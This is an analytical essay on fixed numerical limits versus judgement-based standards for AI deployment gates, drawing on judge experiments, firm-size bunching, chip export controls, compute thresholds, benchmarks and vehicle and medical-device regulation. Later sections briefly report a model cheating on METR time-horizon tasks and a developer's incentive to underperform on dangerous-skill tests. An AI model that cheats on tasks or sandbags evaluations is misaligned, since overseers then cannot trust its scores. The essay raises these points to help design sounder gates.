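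The effect on the company's behaviour depends on the size of the hindsight bias. In the earlier example of effort under uncertain standards, the best effort was 200 (in thousands of dollars), which left customers with expected harm of 360. If hindsight leads courts to demand 300, the company will spend 300, because spending 200 and paying for the harm would cost it 560. If courts demand 400, it will spend 400 for the same reason. But if the bias is so strong that courts find fault whatever the company did, negligence becomes strict liability in practice. The company then pays for all harm, so it goes back to spending 200, which minimises the sum of its effort and the harm. A moderate bias can therefore distort effort more than an extreme one.

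A reviewer who decides before release avoids part of this problem because she doesn't yet know whether the agent will cause an accident. But she knows how earlier releases turned out, and a good record can mislead her. If each release has a 1% chance of a serious accident, ten releases will pass without one about 90% of the time. If the chance is 5%, the same record will still occur about 60% of the time. Ten releases without a serious accident are therefore weak evidence that the risk is nearer 1% than 5%.

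A reviewer may also expect her managers or a court to judge her decision in hindsight if something goes wrong, which gives her a reason to refuse agents she thinks are safe enough. Recording the estimated chance of an accident and the evidence for it before release would help, because anyone who later judged the decision could see what the reviewers knew. Drafters who revise a fixed limit after an accident need the same kind of record, since hindsight could lead them to make the new limit too strict.

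The order of a review can also matter. Wills, introducing a study of language models, cites research in which the order of evidence and requests for interim evaluations influenced how legal professionals, including judges, assessed criminal cases. A gate panel that gives provisional approval before reading the security report could be similarly influenced.

### Language models as judges

A company might use a language model as the reviewer to make its gate cheaper. Eric Posner, who criticised Kaplow's cost model, and Shivam Saran have tested how such models decide legal cases.

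Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of what Spamann and Klöhn found with judges. Law students who took part in the same experiment had behaved much like the model.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, for instance, and told it to take sympathy into account. It still followed precedent, and when it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post about the study, suggests that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The language model Claude wrote the post, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it. The failed prompts don't show that the architecture is responsible,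 because the model could have learned the habit from its training text. Posner later pointed to training on the "official story" that judges tell in their opinions.

The follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, is more relevant to the choice between rules and standards because it repeats Klerman and Spamann's accident case. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in a Czech trade magazine, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally correct outcome in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the judges. The other models varied widely:

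| Model | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

A score of 50% could come from guessing or from always choosing the accident state, which would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. A model that always chose the accident state would look perfectly reliable if a company tested it only on rules. The models all date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to current ones, but the scores show that replacing a reviewing model can change a gate's outcome even when its criterion stays the same.

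GPT-5's perfect score depends on what counts as correct under the standard. The French technology article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains that the scoring follows Klerman and Spamann's assumption that South Dakota law requires the court to apply the law of the shared home state. If that is the only acceptable answer, the standard works like a rule in this case, and GPT-5 recognised it. If the standard leaves judges some freedom, a judge who applied the other state's law wasn't necessarily wrong.

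Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a strict rule when it would produce a bad result. That is a reasonable defence of discretion, but the accident case gives it little support. Its judges tended to apply the old rule where they should have applied a standard, and they didn't favour the more sympathetic party. Human judges in this experiment also made occasional factual and legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

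### Using a model to review a gate

These results are fairly encouraging for automated review under a rule. A model that follows the text and ignores the team leader's charm could count errors, check whether an agent asked for identification, and detect missing documents. The company would still need to test it on files with known answers.

The experiments are weaker evidence of how a model would apply a standard like "acceptable risk". American courts have applied the most-significant-relationship standard for decades, so a model can learn its usual meaning from a great deal of legal writing. There may be no such writing about what risk is acceptable for the first agent that can change customers' bank details.

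*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) is more optimistic. It argues that standards usually cost more to apply than rules, but that this is "flipped" for AI. Rules are too brittle to specify everything an AI agent should do, whereas an AI system that has learned a standard doesn't need a court to settle its meaning. The paper is about telling AI agents how to behave, but a reviewing model could have the same advantage, which would put e close to zero in the break-even calculation.

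However, cheap decisions are useful only if they are reasonably stable. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models to interpret legal text and found that their answers were unstable when the form of the question changed. The answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with human judgements, and the correlation varied greatly between models and versions of the question.

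Different models may also have learned different standards. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise people must keep or one they may break if they pay damages. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, a product manager at the legal software company Filevine, argues that this debate now extends to language models, and that choosing a model is a legal judgement.

Models can also agree with people and still depart from a criterion's purpose. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2026) found that models reproduce some unexpected patterns in how laypeople judge what is reasonable. In negligence cases, for example, both give more weight to whether a precaution is customary than to whether it is worth its cost. A model that does this might accept a missing safeguard because other telephone companies also leave it out.

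Teams could also exploit this instability. If a reviewing model approves an unsafe agent for 20% of the possible wordings of its safety report, a team that submits five independently worded reports has about a 67% chance of at least one approval. The company could limit resubmissions, or have the model assess several rewritten versions of each report and send the case to a person whenever the verdicts differ. However, running the same model more often wouldn't correct a bias that affects every version.

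Asking a model to explain its decision may not reveal what drove it, as Posner warned in his lecture. The reasons people wrote in the war crimes experiment had the same defect. With a model, though, a company can easily change one fact in a file, such as the expected revenue from the launch, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Testing the effect of oversight

The two experiments with judges did not vary whether an outsider would review the decision, so they don't test the prediction that unsupervised decision-makers come to use discretion in their own interest. The judges also had nothing to gain from the outcome. A manager at a deployment gate, by contrast, may have promised investors the launch and will probably have to work with the same team again next month.

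The telephone company could study oversight directly by giving reviewers files on past agents whose later behaviour it knows. Half the reviewers would work under the error limit and half under "acceptable risk". Within each half, the company could tell some reviewers that an outside auditor would check their verdicts, and promise some of them a bonus for every approval.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers without a bonus approve 30% of unsafe agents and reviewers with one approve 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 160 independent verdicts in each group. Having 16 reviewers assess ten files each would provide less information, because a lenient reviewer is likely to be lenient about all ten.

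Old files also can't show how well either criterion works on new technology. To test that, the company would have to set its error limit now, leave it unchanged, and apply both criteria to future agents. It could then compare the verdicts with how those agents behaved after release, but it wouldn't have this information for blocked agents unless it released some of them under close supervision.

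## How fixed numerical limits have held up

Carmakers, employers and chip companies, unlike the judges in those experiments, can gain a great deal by staying on the right side of a numerical limit. Their behaviour therefore tests the predictions about avoidance and obsolescence.

### Crowding at the limit

When people adjust their behavior to meet a limit, more cases than expected fall just within it and fewer fall just outside. In an invented example, many companies test account agents under a rule that allows up to two serious errors. If 30 agents made one error and 15 made four, we might expect about 25 to have made two and 20 to have made three. If 38 made two and only seven made three, about 13 agents have probably moved from just over the limit to just within it.

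Economists call this bunching. They estimate a smooth curve from cases far from the limit, where nobody has a reason to move, and then count the excess over that curve on one side of the limit and the shortage on the other. From this they can tell roughly how many cases moved, but not whether the 13 teams improved their agents or merely avoided the limit.

Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, studied fuel-economy ratings in the United States. A notch is a point where a tiny change in behaviour causes a jump in a tax or subsidy. The Gas Guzzler Tax has one at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax is zero, while the tax on a car rated slightly lower is $1,000. The mandatory labels on new cars create similar thresholds, because they round the rating to a whole number. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers precisely manipulated their ratings so that cars just qualified for the better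 treatment.

A carmaker that raises a model's fuel-economy rating from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves $1,000 in tax on every car, while a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year saves about 2.4 gallons of fuel annually. The improvement may be real, but it is tiny compared with the tax saving.

### French firms with 49 employees

French employers take on several duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council, forming a health and safety committee and sharing profits with their staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses French firms' tax returns from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. Its main estimates are for manufacturing, which had about 200,000 firms.

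The number of firms normally falls with size in a pattern called a power law, which looks like a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. In the French tax data, the line breaks near 50 employees. There are more firms than the power law predicts just below 50, with a peak at 49, and fewer from 50 to about 58. Above that, the line resumes with the same slope but lower down. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay at exactly the same size for two years running (about 12%) than firms with 47 (4%).

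Garicano and colleagues infer the cost of the duties mainly from the lower line. If the duties make every worker more expensive, firms above the limit hire fewer people, which leaves fewer firms at each size. Their main estimate is that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, which in their model means about 9% fewer firms at each size above the gap.

That estimate relies on a figure from earlier research for how quickly extra workers become less productive as a firm grows. Other values for that figure gave costs from 0.7% to 5.9%. The estimated total loss to France is 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly to the duties, and 1.3% if wages are fully flexible.

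These figures hold only if the firms really stayed small. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, argue that many had more employees than they reported. Employers state their own headcount on their tax returns, while payroll records list every employee for whom the firm pays social security contributions, and false entries in those records can bring heavy fines. When the researchers recalculated the 2006 headcounts from payroll records, using the tax return's definition, the peak at 49 disappeared.

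The working paper *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* compares firms' declared and real headcounts for 2002 to 2015. Just below 50 real employees, about half of firms declared too few. At 50, the share rose sharply to about 70%. Careless counting wouldn't produce a jump at exactly that point. Declarations that were one employee short became much more common at 50 real employees, and those that were two short did so at 51. In both cases, the firm declared 49. The paper concludes that a large proportion of employers manipulate the figure.

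Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much. They argued that workers are hard to hide, and noted that France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. But according to Askenazy and colleagues, the headcount on a tax return doesn't affect the tax, and labour inspectors have no interest in it because labour law counts employees differently. Garicano and colleagues also found that investment per worker rose near the threshold, which they took as a sign that firms were really adjusting. However, a firm with 53 workers that declares 49 will appear to invest 8% more per worker without having changed anything.

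The two groups disagree about what the payroll data show. Garicano and colleagues see a weaker break at 50 and say their cost estimate still holds, because it depends mostly on the lower line above the gap. Askenazy and colleagues see no break. Their firm-by-firm comparison is strong evidence that much of the peak at 49 comes from under-reporting, and they found that firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as the others. The comparison is weaker evidence about the lower line, so it doesn't refute the 2.3% estimate by itself.

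In practice, the duties depended on the declared headcount. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but barely changed when the actual headcount reached 50. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that this is because the legal headcount is hard to calculate and isn't public, so a union looking for firms without a council can use only the declared figure.

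This is good evidence for the prediction that developers will avoid limits on measures they can adjust. The pile-up among French firms was clear only in the headcount they could easily change. Whoever runs a gate that relies on a score reported by the developer is in the same position as the French unions. A gate that uses records the developer can't easily alter, such as a payment processor's log of refunds, should be harder to get around.

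But bunching doesn't measure harm. Employees without a works council might lose a great deal or almost nothing, and Askenazy and colleagues say researchers still need to evaluate the benefits of each duty separately.

### Chips designed around a limit

American export controls on AI chips show avoidance without any need for statistics, because one company openly designed products to fit the numbers.

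On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The new limit applied to chips that had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Processing performance combines operations per second with the length of the numbers a chip handles. The data transfer condition made some sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

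The limit applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that failed either one. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept the processing speed of its A100 chip, cut its data transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800.

About a year later, BIS (2023) removed the data-exchange condition. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Export Compliance Daily reports that BIS explained the change by saying that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

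BIS's new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), kept the performance limit and added a second measure, performance density (performance divided by chip area). According to the legal news site Mondaq, the top tier covers any chip with a performance of at least 4,800, as well as any chip with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A density limit prevents manufacturers from avoiding a performance limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a performance of 5,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.25. A manufacturer could cut the design in half and sell two chips with a performance of 2,500 each, well under the 4,800 limit. But each chip would also have half the area, so the density would still be 6.25 and the rule would still cover them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls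 Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, describes the measure as a way to prevent this sort of workaround.

The fix made the rule more over-inclusive. CSET points out that the revised rule controls many more chips, including powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, not just those developers need to train frontier models. BIS partly compensated by adding a lower tier and considering whether a company designed or marketed a chip for data centres. These changes made the rule longer and more complicated, as one would expect from the theory of avoidance.

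It also created new thresholds. One boundary of the lower tier is a performance of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a performance of 2,368. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 anyway, so staying below the published limits no longer guaranteed a sale. In January 2026 BIS began to review some applications to sell more powerful chips to China case by case, provided that the chips stayed below new numerical ceilings and the exporter met security conditions. The controls now combine rules with a good deal of official judgement.

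This history supports the prediction about avoidance more directly than the French data do, but it concerns one product line and one dominant company. It is also unclear how much harm the avoidance did. Chinese developers could not train models as efficiently with A800s as with A100s, so the 2022 limit may have achieved part of its purpose even while Nvidia was avoiding it.

### Training compute as a measure of scope

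The best-known numerical limits in AI law determine which models have special obligations, not whether a particular model may be released. They are based on training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 to determine which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

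*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, written before the revocation, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Either proxy can become less accurate. For example, better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold may become under-inclusive.

The link between training compute and capability can fail. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI needed less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had focused more on the later stages of training, which gave better returns at the time. A compute threshold set between the two models' totals would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, and more compute still tends to produce more capable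 models, so compute is still worth considering, but this reversal is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

Compute thresholds can also become over-inclusive as computing gets cheaper. A threshold that covers only the largest companies today may eventually cover a university laboratory. Two versions of a Californian bill, SB 1047, were meant to address these opposite problems. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second condition would have covered efficient models that fell below the threshold. The final version replaced it with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded models that became cheap to train. The governor vetoed the bill, so neither version was tested in practice.

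The AI Act has a partial remedy. Models that meet its threshold count as high-impact, but the European Commission can also designate models below it after considering their capabilities, number of users and other factors. The Commission can change the threshold too. The threshold therefore works as a rule for most models, and a standard is available for those it misses.

Applying any numerical limit requires deciding which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about crashed training runs and artificial data, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) try to solve the wider problem in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They are most concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Suppose the teacher takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train and the new model takes 2 × 10^24. The new model's own training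 uses a fifth of the European threshold, but the project uses more than twice the threshold if the teacher's training also counts.

Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that produced its V3 model partly by distilling another of its models, R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 excludes the cost of training R1. They would count everything a developer spends on a project, except work done purely to reduce risks to society and the compute used to create resources that others have made freely available. The exception for free resources needs a limit, because a developer could publish a half-finished model, continue training it and count only the additional training. They suggest that regulators might count a developer's own open releases from the previous six months.

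They also want separate thresholds for compute and cost, because a developer can trade one for the other. Machine-written data are cheap but require a lot of compute, so a developer could stay under a compute threshold by paying people to write more of its data. That requires no compute, but it is expensive and would bring the developer closer to the cost threshold.

These proposals would make avoidance harder, but there is little evidence yet of how common it is. Few companies train models anywhere near the thresholds, and they rarely publish their compute, so nobody can check whether models cluster just below 10^25, as economists did for firms with 49 employees. DeepSeek's budget shows how flexible the accounting is, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was trying to avoid a law.

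### When a test stops separating models

Test scores measure capability more directly than compute does, but they can go out of date quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart.

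The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. A gate written in July 2025 would therefore have needed revising even if no model had improved. For example, if it required extra review for any model that solved 25 problems, the threshold would have risen from 50% of the problems to 58%.

The effect of saturation on a gate depends on the purpose of its limit. If a model must score at least 90% on a test of careful work to be released, saturation means that every strong model passes and the test no longer blocks anything. But if a score above 50% on a test of dangerous skills triggers stronger safeguards, every strong model needs those safeguards once the test is saturated, which may be what the drafters wanted. They would need a harder test only if they also wanted to distinguish dangerous models from extremely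 dangerous ones.

FrontierMath was also built to track progress in mathematics, so its saturation doesn't show that any release decision went wrong. Developers compete for high scores on mathematics benchmarks, but a high score on a test of dangerous skills brings restrictions. A developer might therefore have reason to score lower, and the test could appear to last much longer than it should. This makes the lifespan of public benchmarks only a rough guide to how long gates will last.

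### One model, several scores

Before a test is saturated, its result may depend on details that a numerical limit doesn't specify. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must figure out how unfamiliar interactive environments work. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

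The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each situation to the model and sends back its actions. The lower score used the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher score used a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. If a gate had a limit of 80%, Astra would score below it with the first harness and above it with the second.

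Both scores are valid. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. A reviewer who wants to know what Astra can do for its users should prefer the harness closer to the product they will get. If users can add their own software, she may need the highest score anyone can obtain.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported an even wider spread in a June 2026 post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR puts GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. It doesn't consider these figures robust.

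If a gate required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the three ways of scoring it. With a limit of 100 hours, it would need them under only one. The largest of the three estimates is about 24 times the smallest, which would equal about a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months.

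The drafters could specify beforehand that cheating counts as failure. That seems natural if the limit is meant to show how much honest work a model can do. But if it is meant to identify models that are hard to control, counting cheating as failure makes a model look safer when it may be more worrying than one that fails without cheating. It would be better to report cheating separately than to include it only in an average.

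If a gate sets a limit of 40 hours but leaves open details such as the scoring method, the limit is partly a standard, because someone fills in those details after seeing the results. When that person works for the developer, choosing the scoring method gives them nearly as much room for a self-serving reading as interpreting "acceptable risk" would.

### Lifetimes and the break-even point

In the account agent's break-even calculation, a rule took 1,000 extra hours to write and saved 100 hours per expansion, so it had to govern ten expansions to make up for the extra time. The next table combines those invented hours with the lifetimes described above. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, about six months before Astra's scores.

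| Limit | Observed lifetime | Expansions a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Data-exchange limit on chips | 12 months | 10 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 14 months | About 9 |
| ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's features | 6 months | 20 |

On the Standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 still had room to separate models in September 2026, so even its lifetime depends on how one scores it.

A telephone company that makes 20 expansions a year would break even or better in every row. A frontier developer that released four new models a year would not break even in any row, because even a rule that lasted 14 months would govern only about five releases. These results support the prediction that the number of expansions per version of the rule matters more than speed alone, but only as arithmetic. They don't show that the frontier developer's reviewers would judge well without a numerical limit.

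The answer for the frontier developer would change if an update took 300 hours instead of 1,000. Each version would then need to govern only three releases, and a limit that lasted 14 months would be worth updating. Raising a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 might take that little time. Replacing compute with another measure would probably take longer, because the drafters would have to work out again what to count and how developers might avoid it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to prepare for both kinds of change.

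Casper and colleagues suggest updating compute thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. For a developer that releases four models a year, each quarterly version would govern only one release, too few to justify even 300 hours of work. But a regulator's threshold applies to every developer. If ten developers each released four models a year, each quarterly version would govern ten releases, enough to justify a complete redraft.

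## Gates for automated vehicles and medical software

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both decide whether companies may expand their use of AI systems. The DMV uses fixed numbers to decide which companies may apply, then uses judgement to decide which applicants pass. The FDA can use its judgement once, to approve a set of tests and limits that a developer then applies to its own later updates.

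### California's three permits

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs three DMV permits in turn. The first allows testing with a human driver ready to take over, and the second allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat. Only the third, for deployment, lets the company charge passengers. In April 2026, the DMV adopted new versions of its rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The table shows the main requirements for an ordinary driverless car.

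| Step | Fixed in advance | Judged by the DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages | Whether the application is "sufficient" |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles of self-driving with a test driver | Whether the application is "sufficient" |
| Deployment | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | Whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk" |
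| Later changes to a deployment permit | 25,000 miles of testing | Whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk" |

Heavy trucks need ten times the mileage at each step, although the company can drive much of it in other states. Once the cars are on the road, the company must meet other fixed requirements, such as having staff answer emergency calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and reporting its mileage every quarter.

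The DMV must approve a deployment application if it is complete and the testing satisfies the department that the system doesn't pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the rules never define "unreasonable risk". The company has to submit a safety case, which the DMV may show to outside experts. But the rules define a safety case as an argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, so the company still has to guess how much risk the DMV will accept.

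The DMV can therefore refuse a company that has driven the required miles, but it can't approve one that hasn't. American tax law has a similar one-way override.

That override matters because mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. The rules require a minimum distance but set no maximum number of crashes. A driverless car that causes a serious crash once every 500,000 miles on average would still have about a 90% chance of finishing its 50,000 driverless miles without one. A truck with the same crash rate would have only about a 37% chance of finishing its 500,000 miles without one, so the requirement for trucks is a much better test.

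A company could also choose easy miles. It has to test "throughout" its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it designed the vehicle for. But the rules don't say how to divide the miles among those conditions, so a company might drive 45,000 of them on quiet roads. It must also give the DMV its recent collision reports and records of hard braking, which help the department judge what happened during those miles.

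### Which changes need another review

Seven kinds of change to a deployed service need the DMV's approval: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, different days or hours, a new vehicle model, the removal of a restriction such as "no driving in fog", and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed.

The drafters anticipated that a company might try to avoid approval by raising its top speed in steps, from 35 to 50 miles per hour and later from 50 to 65. The rule therefore measures each increase from the speed on the approved permit, so the second step would count as an increase of 30 miles per hour and need approval.

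The list is probably over-inclusive in places. A taxi service that wants to close at 1 a.m. instead of midnight has to meet the same 25,000-mile minimum as one that wants to start using motorways. Companies with fewer test cars take longer to meet it. If each car drives itself for 100 miles a day, a company with 50 test cars needs five days and a company with five needs 50 days.

The list may also be under-inclusive, because it doesn't mention a larger fleet or a new version of the driving software. A company must certify that it will update the software when safety requires it, but an update doesn't need approval unless it involves one of the seven changes. A company could therefore replace much of its driving software without another review, although it would need one to change its operating hours. The DMV would have to rely on crash reports and its power to intervene later.

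Reviewing every update could delay urgent repairs, and a rule that covered only "major" updates would need to define "major". But without such reviews, the DMV's gate mostly controls where and when a system operates, and the system itself can change between reviews.

### The suspension of Cruise

The DMV can also apply its judgement after approval. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was involved in a collision in San Francisco that seriously injured a pedestrian. According to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023), the car dragged the pedestrian, a hit-and-run victim, 20 feet.

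On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the department could suspend permits when there was an "unreasonable risk to public safety", and that the suspension had no set length. Cruise could still test with a human driver in the car, as Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported, so it was in effect back at the first of the three permits.

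A drafter probably wouldn't have thought of a rule about cars that keep moving with a pedestrian underneath. The DMV didn't need one, because the standard let it decide what the accident implied about the risk of letting the cars keep driving.

However, the DMV had a second reason for the suspension. Times of San Diego reported that the DMV accused Cruise of having "misrepresented" the safety of its technology, and KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023) reported that the DMV said the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision. The case therefore doesn't show whether the DMV would have suspended the permits over the driving alone. But it does show that an official with wide discretion may still depend on the company for the facts.

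The case also does not show that the DMV's judgement was reliable before the accident. The department had approved Cruise's permits. After an earlier collision with a fire engine, it halved the company's fleet of 300 driverless cars, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023), and the smaller fleet was still on the road in October.

Hindsight may have made the DMV stricter once it knew about the injury. But the DMV was making a decision about future driving, unlike a jury deciding whether a company was careless in the past. The accident was evidence of how the cars might behave in another collision, and the DMV would have been wrong to ignore it.

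### What the 2026 rules made more precise

The new rules normally require the DMV to give 30 days' notice before it suspends a deployment permit for an "unreasonable risk". It can act immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. Misrepresenting safety information is also a ground for immediate suspension, so the DMV could still have suspended Cruise at once under these rules.

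The rules also list milder measures, such as reducing the number of cars, their operating area or their hours, or putting a human back in the vehicle. The DMV still has to judge which measure is appropriate, but companies now know the options.

The department has also dropped its requirement that companies report every disengagement, meaning every time a car leaves self-driving mode, even if the test driver is only being cautious. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A cautious company could look worse than a reckless one, and a company could lower its count by telling its drivers to intervene less.

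During testing with a driver, companies now report the cases where the driver took over because of a failure that kept the system from driving reliably. These cases should be a better proxy for danger than all disengagements. But the company has to decide whether each intervention followed such a failure or was a precaution, which leaves more room for self-serving judgments than counting every disengagement did. In Diver's terms, the DMV's new requirement is more congruent but somewhat less transparent.

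The same document acknowledges that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. The DMV therefore lets each company explain which technical standards and methods it used instead of prescribing a standard. Covington reports that some companies objected to the breadth of the required safety case, but the DMV rejected their concerns.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law uses human drivers as a benchmark for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", which by itself is about as vague as "acceptable risk". But the transport secretary must also publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent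 human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall.

Those two aims can lead to different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers on average, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, cause four injury crashes per million miles, while careful and competent drivers cause two. An automated vehicle that causes three would probably make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would fail the comparison with careful ones.

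The comparison is also less vague than it may sound, because British judges and juries have applied it to human drivers for decades. Careless driving is a criminal offence, which the law defines as driving below the level expected of "a competent and careful driver".

Those precedents help more when an automated vehicle makes a human sort of mistake, such as driving too close to the car in front, than when it does something hardly any human would do. A careful driver who had just hit someone would stop and look, so the Cruise car's behaviour would be easy to judge a failure. It is harder to say how many such failures to allow if the vehicle also avoids hundreds of ordinary crashes. Somebody has to decide whether the vehicle must match a careful driver in every situation or only in its overall record.

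The Act doesn't settle this or set a crash rate. In June 2025, the Department for Transport was still asking for evidence on what the safety principles should contain, and the government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. If the principles include a maximum crash rate for each type of road, much of the standard will become a rule. If they only repeat that vehicles should drive carefully, officials will still have to decide most of what the standard requires when they consider each vehicle.

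### Approving medical software before it changes

The FDA has to deal with the software updates that California's list of changes leaves out. A developer must make a new submission if a change to a medical device could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is a standard, and it could be burdensome for a developer that wants to retrain its AI software every few months. The FDA aims to decide on a routine application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the developer, so a developer that applied every quarter would hardly finish one application before starting the next.

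In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without another submission. The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

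A plan has three parts. In an invented example, a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and alerts a doctor.

- **Description of modifications.** The company says it will retrain the software on new scans to find more bleeds, and extend it to scanners from one additional manufacturer.
- **Modification protocol.** The company says how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The current version finds 180 of 200 bleeds in a test and raises 96 false alarms on 800 healthy scans. A new version must do at least as well on both counts, using scans that played no part in its training.
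- **Impact assessment.** The company sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination. Retraining might improve the overall result but make the software worse on older scanners, for example, so the company adds a separate minimum for those.

Suppose a retrained version finds 186 bleeds, raises 90 false alarms and passes the test on older scanners. The company can release it under the plan, keep a record of the tests and tell hospitals what has changed.

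If the next version finds 190 bleeds but raises 130 false alarms, it fails. Many doctors might prefer it, since it finds four more bleeds than the version they have. But the company can't decide after seeing the results that 130 false alarms are acceptable. It would normally need the FDA's approval to change the limit.

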